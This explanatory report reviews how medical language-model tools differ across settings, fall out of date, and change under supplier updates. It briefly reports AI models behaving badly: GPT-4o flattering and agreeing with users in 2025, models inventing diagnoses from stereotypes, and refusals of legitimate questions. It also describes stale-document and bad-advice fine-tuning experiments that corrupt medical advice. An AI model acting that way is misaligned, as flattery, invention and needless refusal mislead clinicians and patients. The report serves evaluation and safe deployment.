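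These scores probably exaggerate the models' advantage. Rutunda and colleagues note that graders seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. The Rwandan questions were also cleaner than those a tool would receive in daily use. Nurses had rejected 1,534 of the original 7,143 for faults such as missing information or inaudible recordings, and linguists had corrected the transcripts.

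Neither study shows that the models work equally well everywhere, because neither tested the same models on comparable questions from a richer country. A model could make twice as many mistakes in Rwanda as in Boston and still make fewer than the nearest available doctor. A health ministry deciding whether to introduce a tool cares most about the comparison with local clinicians, while a hospital that wants to rely on an American test result needs the comparison between places.

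### Whether newer models have smaller gaps

The best commercial models now have small gaps between languages, and the improvement began before 2026. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, was among the five models with the smallest losses in HealMed. GPT-4o refused to answer 2% of the open-ended questions in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused none, which is a small sign of progress. The open models in HealMed were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better than those in the table.

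It is less clear whether bias linked to identity has declined. Researchers need to give the same cases to successive models to measure a trend. The GPT-5 study did this and found no improvement, but GPT-5 came out in 2025. Young and Matthews included Beam, an open model released in October 2026, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested were older and mostly small, so their encouraging result may not hold for those companies' newest models.

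### Causes that need different remedies

A clinic that finds a gap needs to know the cause before it can choose a remedy.

| Cause of poor performance | What instructions or local documents can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Explain local terms and abbreviations | Teach a model a language it barely knows |
| Disease frequency | Supply current local figures | Provide figures that nobody has collected |
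| Drugs and tests available | List what the clinic has | Keep the list up to date or replace a missing drug |
| National guidelines | Supply the text | Settle cases the guidelines don't cover |
| Bias linked to identity | Tell the model to ignore irrelevant details | Guarantee that it does so |

Gaps in a model's information about local guidelines and supplies are the easiest to fix, because staff can write down what is missing, as Penda's staff did for their clinics in Kenya. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, which reviewed an earlier version of Penda's tool, found invented information in 3.4% of visits. Most often the model had misread an acronym or a drug name, which a list of local abbreviations might prevent.

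A clinic can check whether such instructions help by running the same cases with and without them. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build test questions from Kenya's national guidelines, and a clinic could use such questions as its cases.

Differences in disease frequency are harder to account for, because a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have a disease where it is rare. Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as common in people with malaria as in people without it. In a clinic where 30% of patients with fever have malaria, a patient with these symptoms has a 63% chance of having it. Where only 1% do, the chance is 4%. The model needs to know how common the disease is locally and use that figure correctly.

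Models can rely far too heavily on what they have learned about groups, and local figures won't help much if stereotypes override them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a student who asked several models about medical images that he had deliberately left out. In 18% of cases, the models invented a diagnosis based on the patient's age, sex and race. When the question concerned a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for about 77% of young Black patients. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Black people among patients with sarcoidosis and high blood pressure more than the older GPT-4 did.

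A clinic can translate each question into English before giving it to the model. Rutunda and colleagues point out that this may improve the answers but adds cost and delay. Translation can also change a result without anyone noticing. Experts rated HealMed's original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, yet their corrections still raised or lowered accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points.

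A supplier could also fine-tune a model on local text, but the benefit may not carry over to other users. Seegmiller and Preum tested small models on general English prompts and found that models tuned on a different group of users lost 88% of comparisons with models tuned on the test group. The groups differed only in when people had started using the service and how often they used it.

Bias linked to a patient's identity can't be corrected by supplying a missing guideline. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, found that better prompts and methods for removing bias showed promise. Deleting the patient's identity from the input doesn't fully solve the problem. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender, the models still treated patients differently according to the gender they inferred. Removing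 gender also changed the advice on managing at home in about 7% of cases, even though the researchers had excluded conditions in which gender mattered. Gender often does matter in ordinary practice, and a tool that isn't told a patient is pregnant could recommend a harmful drug.

### When a different answer is justified

An identity-swap test usually treats any change in the answer as a fault, so a model would look fairer if it ignored details that should change its advice. For example, a doctor might admit a homeless patient with pneumonia but send home one who has a warm bed and someone to help. A patient who needs an interpreter may need a longer appointment.

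Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which differences they would accept. For each characteristic and decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues list which direction of difference doctors could defend. For example, more urgent care for an older patient with chest pain might be acceptable, while weaker pain relief for a Black patient with a broken leg would not. Researchers have to write the list before they see the results, because people can usually think of a reason for a difference once they have seen it.

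By this standard, some of the differences Omar and colleagues found are hard to defend. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences. Some groups have higher rates of depression, which might justify somewhat more screening but can't justify screening every patient with a particular label, whatever brought them to the emergency department.

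A model can also give every group the same wrong answer. In the pain study, one small Llama model treated all groups alike, choosing the high opioid dose in at least 93% of its answers to the clinician's cases, although the clinician had recommended the low dose every time. This may have put all the groups at risk, though Young and Matthews caution that the higher dose could suit some patients. The share of answers that gave the white male patient the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations, so in this task the choice of model and settings affected the dose far more than the patient's race or sex did.

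Judging a model fairly also requires comparing it with clinicians, who have biases of their own. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model with a smaller gap could make care fairer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) allows such a comparison because it records how both clinicians and models respond to the same changes in gender, style and format. But a biased model can affect far more patients than one biased clinician, because hundreds of hospitals may use it.

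Even an unjustified difference in a model's answers may not affect the patient, just as improvements in written plans at Penda's clinics didn't clearly improve patients' results. The clinician might reject a biased suggestion, or might share the bias and follow the suggestion more readily. Tests on written cases can't show which happens more often.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The missing study would test one fixed version of a current model on consecutive real cases, including incomplete and badly written ones, from clinics in several countries. Local clinicians and outside experts would agree on acceptable answers before seeing the model's, so that neither local habit nor foreign practice became the standard by default.

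The researchers would then run every case several times in each of four forms:

- as the clinic recorded it
- translated into English
- with local guidelines, disease rates and a list of available drugs and tests
- with the patient's identity changed.

Comparing the first form with the next two would show how much of the gap between clinics comes from language and how much comes from missing local information. The last form would show whether bias remains when the medical facts are the same.

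If local documents brought the error rate below an agreed limit at nearly every clinic and for every large group of patients, a central test plus well-kept local documents would be enough for most places. This would have to hold at clinics that had not helped write the instructions. If large gaps remained and nobody could predict which clinics would have them, each clinic would need its own test. Researchers would also have to follow patients from the worst-served groups, with and without the tool, and compare how they recovered to find out whether the remaining gaps harm anyone.

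## Whether language models keep up when medical practice changes

Even a model that works equally well in every clinic today can become outdated as medicine changes. Developers train an LLM on text from before a certain date, its training cutoff, and the model lacks newer information until someone retrains it or gives it newer documents. After the cutoff, societies revise their guidelines, new drugs come into use and new diseases appear, as COVID-19 did. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

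A hospital's own protocols are even harder for a model to learn. If the pharmacy runs short of an antibiotic and doctors switch to another, the model can't learn about the switch from public text.

### Outdated advice from before the cutoff

A model's training cutoff date is a poor guide to how current its answers are. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 512 questions on which Cochrane, an international organization that assesses the evidence on medical treatments, had changed its verdict in a later review. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review concluded that they may help a little. Eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions.

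Chance alone would produce many of the outdated answers. Each question had three possible answers (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would pick the outdated one about a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, but the clearer finding is that the models matched the new ones poorly. Training cutoffs can't explain this, because most of the new verdicts came out before them. Vladika and colleagues suggest that older findings have had longer to spread through websites and other papers. In the one training collection they could search, older reviews appeared more often than recent ones.

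*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* used 721 multiple-choice questions about revised guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will follow a guideline just because it was published a year before the cutoff.

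Models also have trouble identifying when a recommendation changed. When asked which of two recommendations applied in each year, GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right point for fewer than 4% of the guidelines. A tool that reviews old records could therefore fault a doctor for care given in 2018 because it didn't follow advice issued in 2024.

### Looking up current documents

Retraining a model is slow, and Guan and colleagues warn that it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns from new data gets worse at things it could do before, such as recognizing a rare condition. Most tools instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents before answering. Software splits the hospital's guidelines into short passages and indexes them. When a clinician asks a question, the software finds the passages that match best and gives them to the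 model with the question. Staff can update the advice by replacing a document.

Language models answer medical questions more accurately when they can look up a single good guideline. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without access to the German national guideline. An automated judge that didn't know which answers had used the guideline found invented or false content in 42% of answers written without it and 4% of those written with it. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, mostly because the weaker models improved. The guideline dated from 2021, so the test doesn't show whether models can replace old knowledge with new.

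Searching more widely is less reliable. In the 721-question test, two research tools that search medical literature changed accuracy on current guidelines by −3.2 to +5.6 percentage points. In one failure, the tool found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered wrongly. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) gave five models research abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and asked about medicines regulated in Australia. The answers became less accurate when the abstracts contradicted one another.

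Ordinary lookup ranks passages by how well they match the question, so it doesn't flag conflicts between guidelines. *ARCagent* (2026) proposes a register that records which guidelines disagree and on which points, so the tool can show clinicians the disagreement. The proposal was built around chronic fatigue syndrome, on which official guidelines contradict each other. But someone would have to keep the register up to date.

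### Old documents in the library

Outdated reference documents can make a tool less accurate than it would be with no documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice had been reversed, 87 of them in medicine. They selected questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then showed it one outdated document. A Llama model no longer gave the right answer in 30% of cases, and a Qwen model in 37%. Also instructing the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%.

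Stronger models can also be misled by outdated documents. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document, probably with the instruction to follow it. Even if the model was only doing as it was told, the result matters because hospitals have good reason to give that instruction. They want the tool to prefer local protocols to what it learned in training, which is dangerous when those protocols are out of date.

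Putting a date on each document did little to help. In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The models mostly failed to infer that the advice had expired. When the text stated when the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A hospital could therefore add a line such as "replaced on 1 March 2026" to every old protocol. Software that ranks newer documents higher also helped when the dates were accurate, lowering by about 5 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that the models abandoned. Wrong dates could make it favour the outdated document.

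Deleting old protocols would be simpler, and probably safer for a tool that only advises on current treatment. A tool that also interprets old records needs the earlier versions, clearly labeled, to explain why a doctor acted as they did.

### Applying a revised recommendation

A model can have the right document and still apply it incompletely. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline for each of 1,709 revisions, and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included every important part of the revision.

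| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An incomplete answer might say that a drug is now recommended but leave out that the advice covers only some patients. Such an omission isn't always serious. Two surgeons checked 300 of the small model's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. The 8% of the best model's answers that weren't clinically correct probably matter more to a hospital than the 22% that were incomplete.

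Telling the small model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't make the answers noticeably more complete. Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-5 to find the revisions, so some errors in the test may have gone unnoticed, although the surgeons' grades broadly agreed with the model's.

The losses at each step add up. Suppose a library holds the current guideline for 95% of questions, the search finds the right passage in 92% of those cases, and the model then applies it correctly 92% of the time. All three steps succeed for only about 80% of questions. The model will answer some of the rest correctly from memory, but those are likely to involve older, better-known facts. When a guideline changes, staff should therefore test the whole tool with questions about the change, because checking that the new guideline is in the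 library tests only the first step.

### Changes in the record

A tool that reads patients' records also depends on how staff keep them. In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) note that note templates, coding systems and patterns of practice change over time, but they don't measure how much each change affects a tool. Their demonstration uses half a million synthetic notes with diagnosis codes from ICD-9, which US hospitals stopped using for billing in 2015. A tool that did well on those notes could still fail with today's codes.

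A new template can remove information as well as rearrange it. If the old admission form asked whether the patient lived alone and the new one doesn't, a tool that plans discharges may treat the missing answer as "no". Staff may not notice, because the form looks complete to them.

Laboratory changes can cause similar mistakes. In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) point out that each laboratory's methods and sample handling affect the data AI receives, so a model may not work equally well in another laboratory. The same could happen within one hospital when it buys a new analyser. If a laboratory starts to report troponin, a sign of heart damage, in nanograms per litre instead of nanograms per millilitre, a result of 0.04 becomes 40. An LLM can interpret the new result correctly if the unit appears next to the number, but not if the record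 system passes on the number alone and the tool's instructions still give the old limit.

The biggest recent change to the record is that AI now drafts much of it, since nearly three-quarters of US hospitals in the 2025 survey used ambient scribes. This could affect other tools in at least three ways:

- The notes may differ in length and style from the ones on which the hospital tested its tools.
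- An error by the scribe can spread. If it records an allergy that the patient never mentioned, a later summary may repeat the allergy and link to the note as proof. The link is correct, but the fact is false.
- A test that uses AI-drafted notes as its standard may partly measure how closely two models agree.

The diagnosis-coding model did worse at a hospital with a different documentation style, which suggests that these effects could be substantial, though the patients there may also have differed.

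A hospital can measure a scribe's effect directly by having a clinician write notes for a sample of visits without seeing the scribe's versions. The hospital would then run its summarizing or coding tool on both notes from each visit and compare the results with a recording of the visit. Because the patient and the visit are the same, any consistent difference must come from the notes.

### How a tool changes the results used to judge it

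A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the flags and prevent 30 of those cases. Only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate, so the share of flags that seem correct falls from 50% to 20%, although the tool hasn't changed. In general,

apparent share correct = true share correct × (1 − share of cases prevented),

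which here is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

The tool also seems to miss more patients. Suppose another 900 patients have no flag and 25 of them deteriorate.

| | If doctors don't see the flags | If doctors see the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 25 of 900 | 25 of 900 |
| Share of flags that seem correct | 50% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorating patients who had a flag | 67% | 44% |

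A hospital that relied on the second column might switch off a tool that was preventing 30 emergencies. Retraining the tool on these records could be worse, because the tool would learn that patients like those 30 are safe and stop flagging them.

A model can also look more accurate than it is because doctors act on its predictions. If a study counts sepsis only when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, an alert that prompts those orders helps create the case it is then credited with predicting. Similarly, if doctors withdraw treatment because a tool predicts that a patient will die, their decision may make the prediction come true.

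This problem also affects LLMs that give advice. Suppose doctors working alone would choose the same treatment as the tool for 70 of 100 patients. When they can see its advice, they switch to the tool's choice for 20 of the other 30. Agreement rises to 90%, but this doesn't show whether the 20 changes were good. If the hospital uses last year's treatment decisions as the right answers for this year's test, it is partly testing the tool against the tool's own advice.

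Silent testing avoids the error because clinicians can't react to output they don't see. It works best before launch. Once a tool is in use, the hospital can hide its output for a random group of patients or clinicians. In the example above, flags in the hidden group would be correct 50% of the time, which measures the tool's accuracy. The gap between 50% and 20% would measure the benefit of acting on the flags. With 100 flagged patients in each group, that estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points.

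Hiding warnings that may save lives is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they work. A hospital could hide them only for borderline cases, but the result would then apply only to those cases. It could also introduce the tool ward by ward in random order and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one in stroke care. A before-and-after comparison is much weaker because it has no wards still waiting to compare against.

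When a tool produces advice or documents, reviewers can often avoid the problem without hiding anything. They can judge the output using only what was known at the time, without seeing what the clinician did next or how the patient fared. This shows whether the advice was reasonable, but not whether it helped.

### Loss of skill

AI tools can also affect clinicians' skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three risks: deskilling, in which clinicians lose an ability they had; never-skilling, in which trainees never develop an ability because AI does the work they would have learned from; and mis-skilling, in which clinicians pick up bad habits from AI's mistakes.

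The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI in these studies marks possible growths on the screen and isn't an LLM. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

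The study covered 1,443 procedures and 19 doctors. The researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. They adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for every difference that might matter. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs further testing.

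A later Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
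|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but after adjustment, they did about as well without it at the end as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This study comes closer to showing what happens when a hospital switches a tool off, because the doctors lost access to it. It wasn't randomized either, and because most doctors did only about 100 to 300 procedures with AI, it can't rule out a loss of skill after years of use.

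*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also points away from deskilling. It reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but included only six doctors. Overall, the colonoscopy evidence shows that loss of skill is possible, but not that it is usual.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to LLMs. Colonoscopy depends heavily on spotting something in an image, while an LLM may take over tasks such as remembering a guideline, writing a history or deciding what matters in a long record. Clinicians need the same abilities to check the model's work. The reviewers at Duke knew how doctors write their notes, which is how they noticed that Scout had added up doses wrongly. A trainee who has always relied on AI summaries might find such a mistake harder to spot.

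A tool is harder to switch off once doctors have become worse at working without it. Suppose doctors choose the right treatment for 80% of patients on their own and 90% with a new tool. Years later, the tool's advice is outdated, and doctors who use it are right only 75% of the time. If they could still reach 80% alone, the hospital should switch it off. If they would now manage only 70% alone, switching it off would harm patients in the short term, so the hospital may keep the tool even though care is worse than before it was introduced.

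A new randomized trial at that hospital would show doctors doing better with the tool than without it, 75% against 70%. This would seem to support keeping the tool, but it wouldn't reveal the loss. To see the whole change, the hospital needs a record of how well its clinicians performed before the tool arrived. Regular sessions without the tool would let the hospital repeat that measurement and give staff practice for when the tool fails.

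## Whether a tested tool stays the same when its supplier updates it

A tool can start giving different answers because its supplier has changed it, even if the hospital keeps its guidelines current and its staff in practice. Often two companies can make such changes, the one that develops the language model and the one that builds it into the record system, as Epic did for the discharge summaries tested in Groningen.

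### What a supplier can change

When a supplier changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, any of its answers can change. Suppliers also change the software and equipment around the model. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that customers may keep sending requests to the same address without knowing that anything behind it has changed.

| What changes | Possible effect in a hospital | What the customer can usually see |
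|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any answer may differ | A new version name or date, but sometimes nothing |
| Hidden instructions that the supplier adds to each request | Answers become longer, more cautious or more agreeable | Nothing, unless the supplier publishes them |
| Safety filters | The tool declines questions about overdoses that it used to answer | Refusals, once staff run into them |
| Search component | The tool finds different guidelines | The sources it cites, but not how it chose them |
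| Equipment that runs the model | Some answers get worse or contain stray characters | Nothing, until the supplier reports a fault |
| Retirement of a version | The hospital has to move to another model | An announced date |

Equipment faults can affect many customers at once. Chishti and colleagues cite three that Anthropic reported in its Claude service in 2025. One misdirected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests and another put stray characters into answers, but the model's name stayed the same throughout.

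Hospital software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), where the customer can often request a version with a particular date, while chat websites tend to show only a product name. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) lists several dated versions all called "GPT-4" and warns that a review combining studies of "GPT-4" may not describe any system a clinician could use. Researchers following TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical LLM research, report the model's name, version and date, and a hospital could record the same details for its own tests.

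A model can also behave differently on its website and through its API. In 2025, GPT-4o began to flatter ChatGPT users and agree with almost anything they suggested. According to the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, this problem never affected the API. A hospital that tested GPT-4o only through the API would have missed a problem that its patients could encounter when using ChatGPT at home.

### A small model trained on bad advice

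A little extra training can greatly change a model's safety advice. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) further trained a very small version of the open model Qwen2.5 (half a billion weights) on deliberately wrong medical advice. One training example was advice to a person with chest pressure and shortness of breath to relax and wait a few days.

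The researchers then gave the original and retrained models the same 93 descriptions of urgent problems. The share of answers that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. They also trained a copy in the same way on correct advice. Its answers didn't change by more than chance would explain, so the bad advice caused the drop, not the extra training itself.

This is weak evidence about commercial updates. No supplier would knowingly train a medical tool on such text, and the original model was already unfit for patients because it failed to recommend urgent care in 71% of urgent cases. The researchers also scored the answers by searching for key phrases, which could miss advice worded differently. The model's small size alone doesn't explain the result, because a model 16 times larger recommended urgent care in 46.2% of urgent cases before it was trained on bad advice and in 2.2%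 afterward. The experiment shows that training can do this kind of damage, but not how often suppliers' updates do.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also changed only the text that a model received before each question. Three short examples of confident diagnosis added about one overconfident phrase, such as "you most likely have", to every two answers. Ten examples that didn't mention medicine, on tasks such as fixing computer code and planning projects, made the medical answers more cautious. A supplier could therefore change a tool's medical advice by rewriting instructions that seem unrelated to it.

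### Differences between commercial versions

The clearest medical evidence comes from a hospital in Nanjing, China. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the same 321 transcripts of follow-up calls on three dates. The model had to work out, for example, whether the patient had died, been in hospital or had surgery.

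| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, but the errors were different. GPT-4 missed 8.3% of the true "yes" answers in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2023, but raised far fewer false alarms. A hospital that used the model to find patients who needed a call back would have been worse off, and couldn't have seen this from the overall score. Shi and colleagues had an interest in finding GPT-4 unstable because they had built a rival model, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

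Other comparisons show gains. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, put 191 questions from the UK medical licensing exam to "GPT-4" in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. The questions were on a public website and the model could browse the web, so better searching may account for some of the rise.

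Small studies can easily mislead about the effect of an update. In *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models in cervical dysplasia*, ChatGPT-4o matched the reference answer in 16 of 23 cases (69.57%) and ChatGPT-5 in 15 (65.22%), a difference of one patient. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some answers improved and others got worse, but with so few scenarios it is hard to separate the effect of updates from ordinary variation.

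A newer model can also be more capable overall but more dangerous in one respect. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models take account of genetic changes that make a tumour resistant to a drug. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at distinguishing suitable from unsuitable drugs. Yet in 11.9% of cases it strongly recommended a drug that wouldn't work, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4o, because it gave firmer advice when it endorsed a treatment.

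*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers had almost disappeared from some kinds of LLM answer, falling from 26.3% of answers in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A clinic that relied on the model to tell patients to see a doctor would have had to add that warning itself.

The largest set of real conversations comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which collected ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 conversations about health. An automated judge rated about one in five of these as high-risk, but no clinician graded the full set. The high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have started asking newer versions riskier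 questions, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the version from the effect of the period in which people used it.

### Better averages with new failures

The most precise measurements of recent updates used general questions, not medical ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions on academic knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, and counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

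The average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but results got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but barely fell when marking ignored small differences in format. A doctor might not notice such differences, but they could stop a record system from reading the answer.

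*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether several signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer, could predict which cases a model would start getting wrong after an update. None worked across all tasks, so a hospital can't limit its checks to answers the new model seems unsure about.

### Testing an update before using it

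The hospital first locks the tool to the version it tested, if the supplier allows this. It asks for a dated model and keeps a copy of its instructions, settings and reference documents. McKinney and colleagues also advise running each test case in a fresh session, so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. Equipment faults or changes in a web search can still affect a locked version. A hospital gets more control by running an open model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the model itself.

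Before any change, staff rerun a set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a compact set that covers the main tasks and past failures. At Duke, the set would include the notes that led Scout to add up doses wrongly. Reviewers check the new answers for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private information, but don't require them to match the old ones word for word. Chishti and colleagues would set a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, so that good results on easy tasks can't make up for a dangerous fault.

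Staff should compare the versions case by case. Suppose a hospital has 500 test cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 430 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

The update fixes 30 cases but breaks 20 that used to work, raising the score from 90% to 92%. If several of the broken cases involve a missed allergy, the hospital should refuse the update despite the better score. The improvement may also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the 50 changed cases would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

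Running each case once isn't enough to detect a decline reliably. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the new one 60%. A hospital that runs each version once will see a right answer turn into a wrong one only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and will otherwise miss the decline. Fifty runs, as in Xu and Wu's study, may be impractical for every case, but the hospital could repeat the most dangerous ones.

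Next, the hospital runs the old and new versions side by side on current patients. Clinicians see only the old version's output, so this is a silent test of the new one. It can reveal problems that the stored cases are too old to contain. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for such comparisons:

drift = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

Clinicians can give the same patient messages to the old and updated versions of a tool and compare the type of response, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the question to a person. If the versions differ on 40 of 1,000 messages, clinicians can read those 40 first. This comparison misses cases in which both versions answer but one gives the wrong dose, so clinicians also need to grade a random sample of the rest.

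If the new version causes trouble after launch, the hospital rolls back to the old one. It has to restore the old instructions and documents as well, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions. Rolling back can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which used LLMs to judge search results, found that returning to an older model after a successful upgrade could break more cases than the upgrade had. Rolling back also doesn't fix faulty notes already in patients' records, which staff have to find and correct.

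### Seven versions of Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe is an ambient scribe that turns a conversation into proposed entries in the patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes how Hyperscribe's supplier, Canvas Medical, compared seven versions and required each change to pass a test before release. The company ran this work itself.

Twenty clinicians wrote marking criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real visits. The company generated ten notes per case with each version, half with OpenAI models and half with Anthropic models, and scored them automatically against the criteria. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%.

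Nearly all of the rise came with the fifth version, which used newer underlying models and scored 94.7%. The first four versions scored between 83% and 84%, even though the company had rewritten instructions and reorganized how the tool worked. The sixth sent simpler steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20% to 30% without lowering the score.

Testing a version cost about $3,600 in computing. The clinicians' 919 hours cost more, although the company can reuse their criteria. Users' comments also revealed faults that marking the notes could not, such as a paused recording that users couldn't stop.

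The results are encouraging but probably make the tool look better than it is. The real cases came from only 168 patients and were reused for every version, so the score could improve more than the tool's performance on other patients. A quarter of the notes from the later versions still scored about 80% or less. The study doesn't report how many cases got worse from one version to the next, which is what a hospital most needs to know before accepting an update.

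### A control sample for language models

Medical laboratories regularly run control samples through their analysers. If a sample with a known glucose level gives the wrong reading, staff look for the fault before trusting patients' results. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel* (Harada, 2026) proposes a similar check for models that communicate with patients.

The panel contains no medical questions. In each of 190 trials, the model imagines two things as solid objects of the same size and chooses the harder one. Some are materials, from marshmallow to steel, and others are ideas such as kindness, justice and death. Harada converts the choices into hardness scores with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

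chance that the model chooses A over B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the scores of A and B. He then rescales the scores so that marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. ChatGPT 5.4 put kindness at 14 and death at 87. After an update, a hospital would repeat the panel and investigate if the scores had moved.

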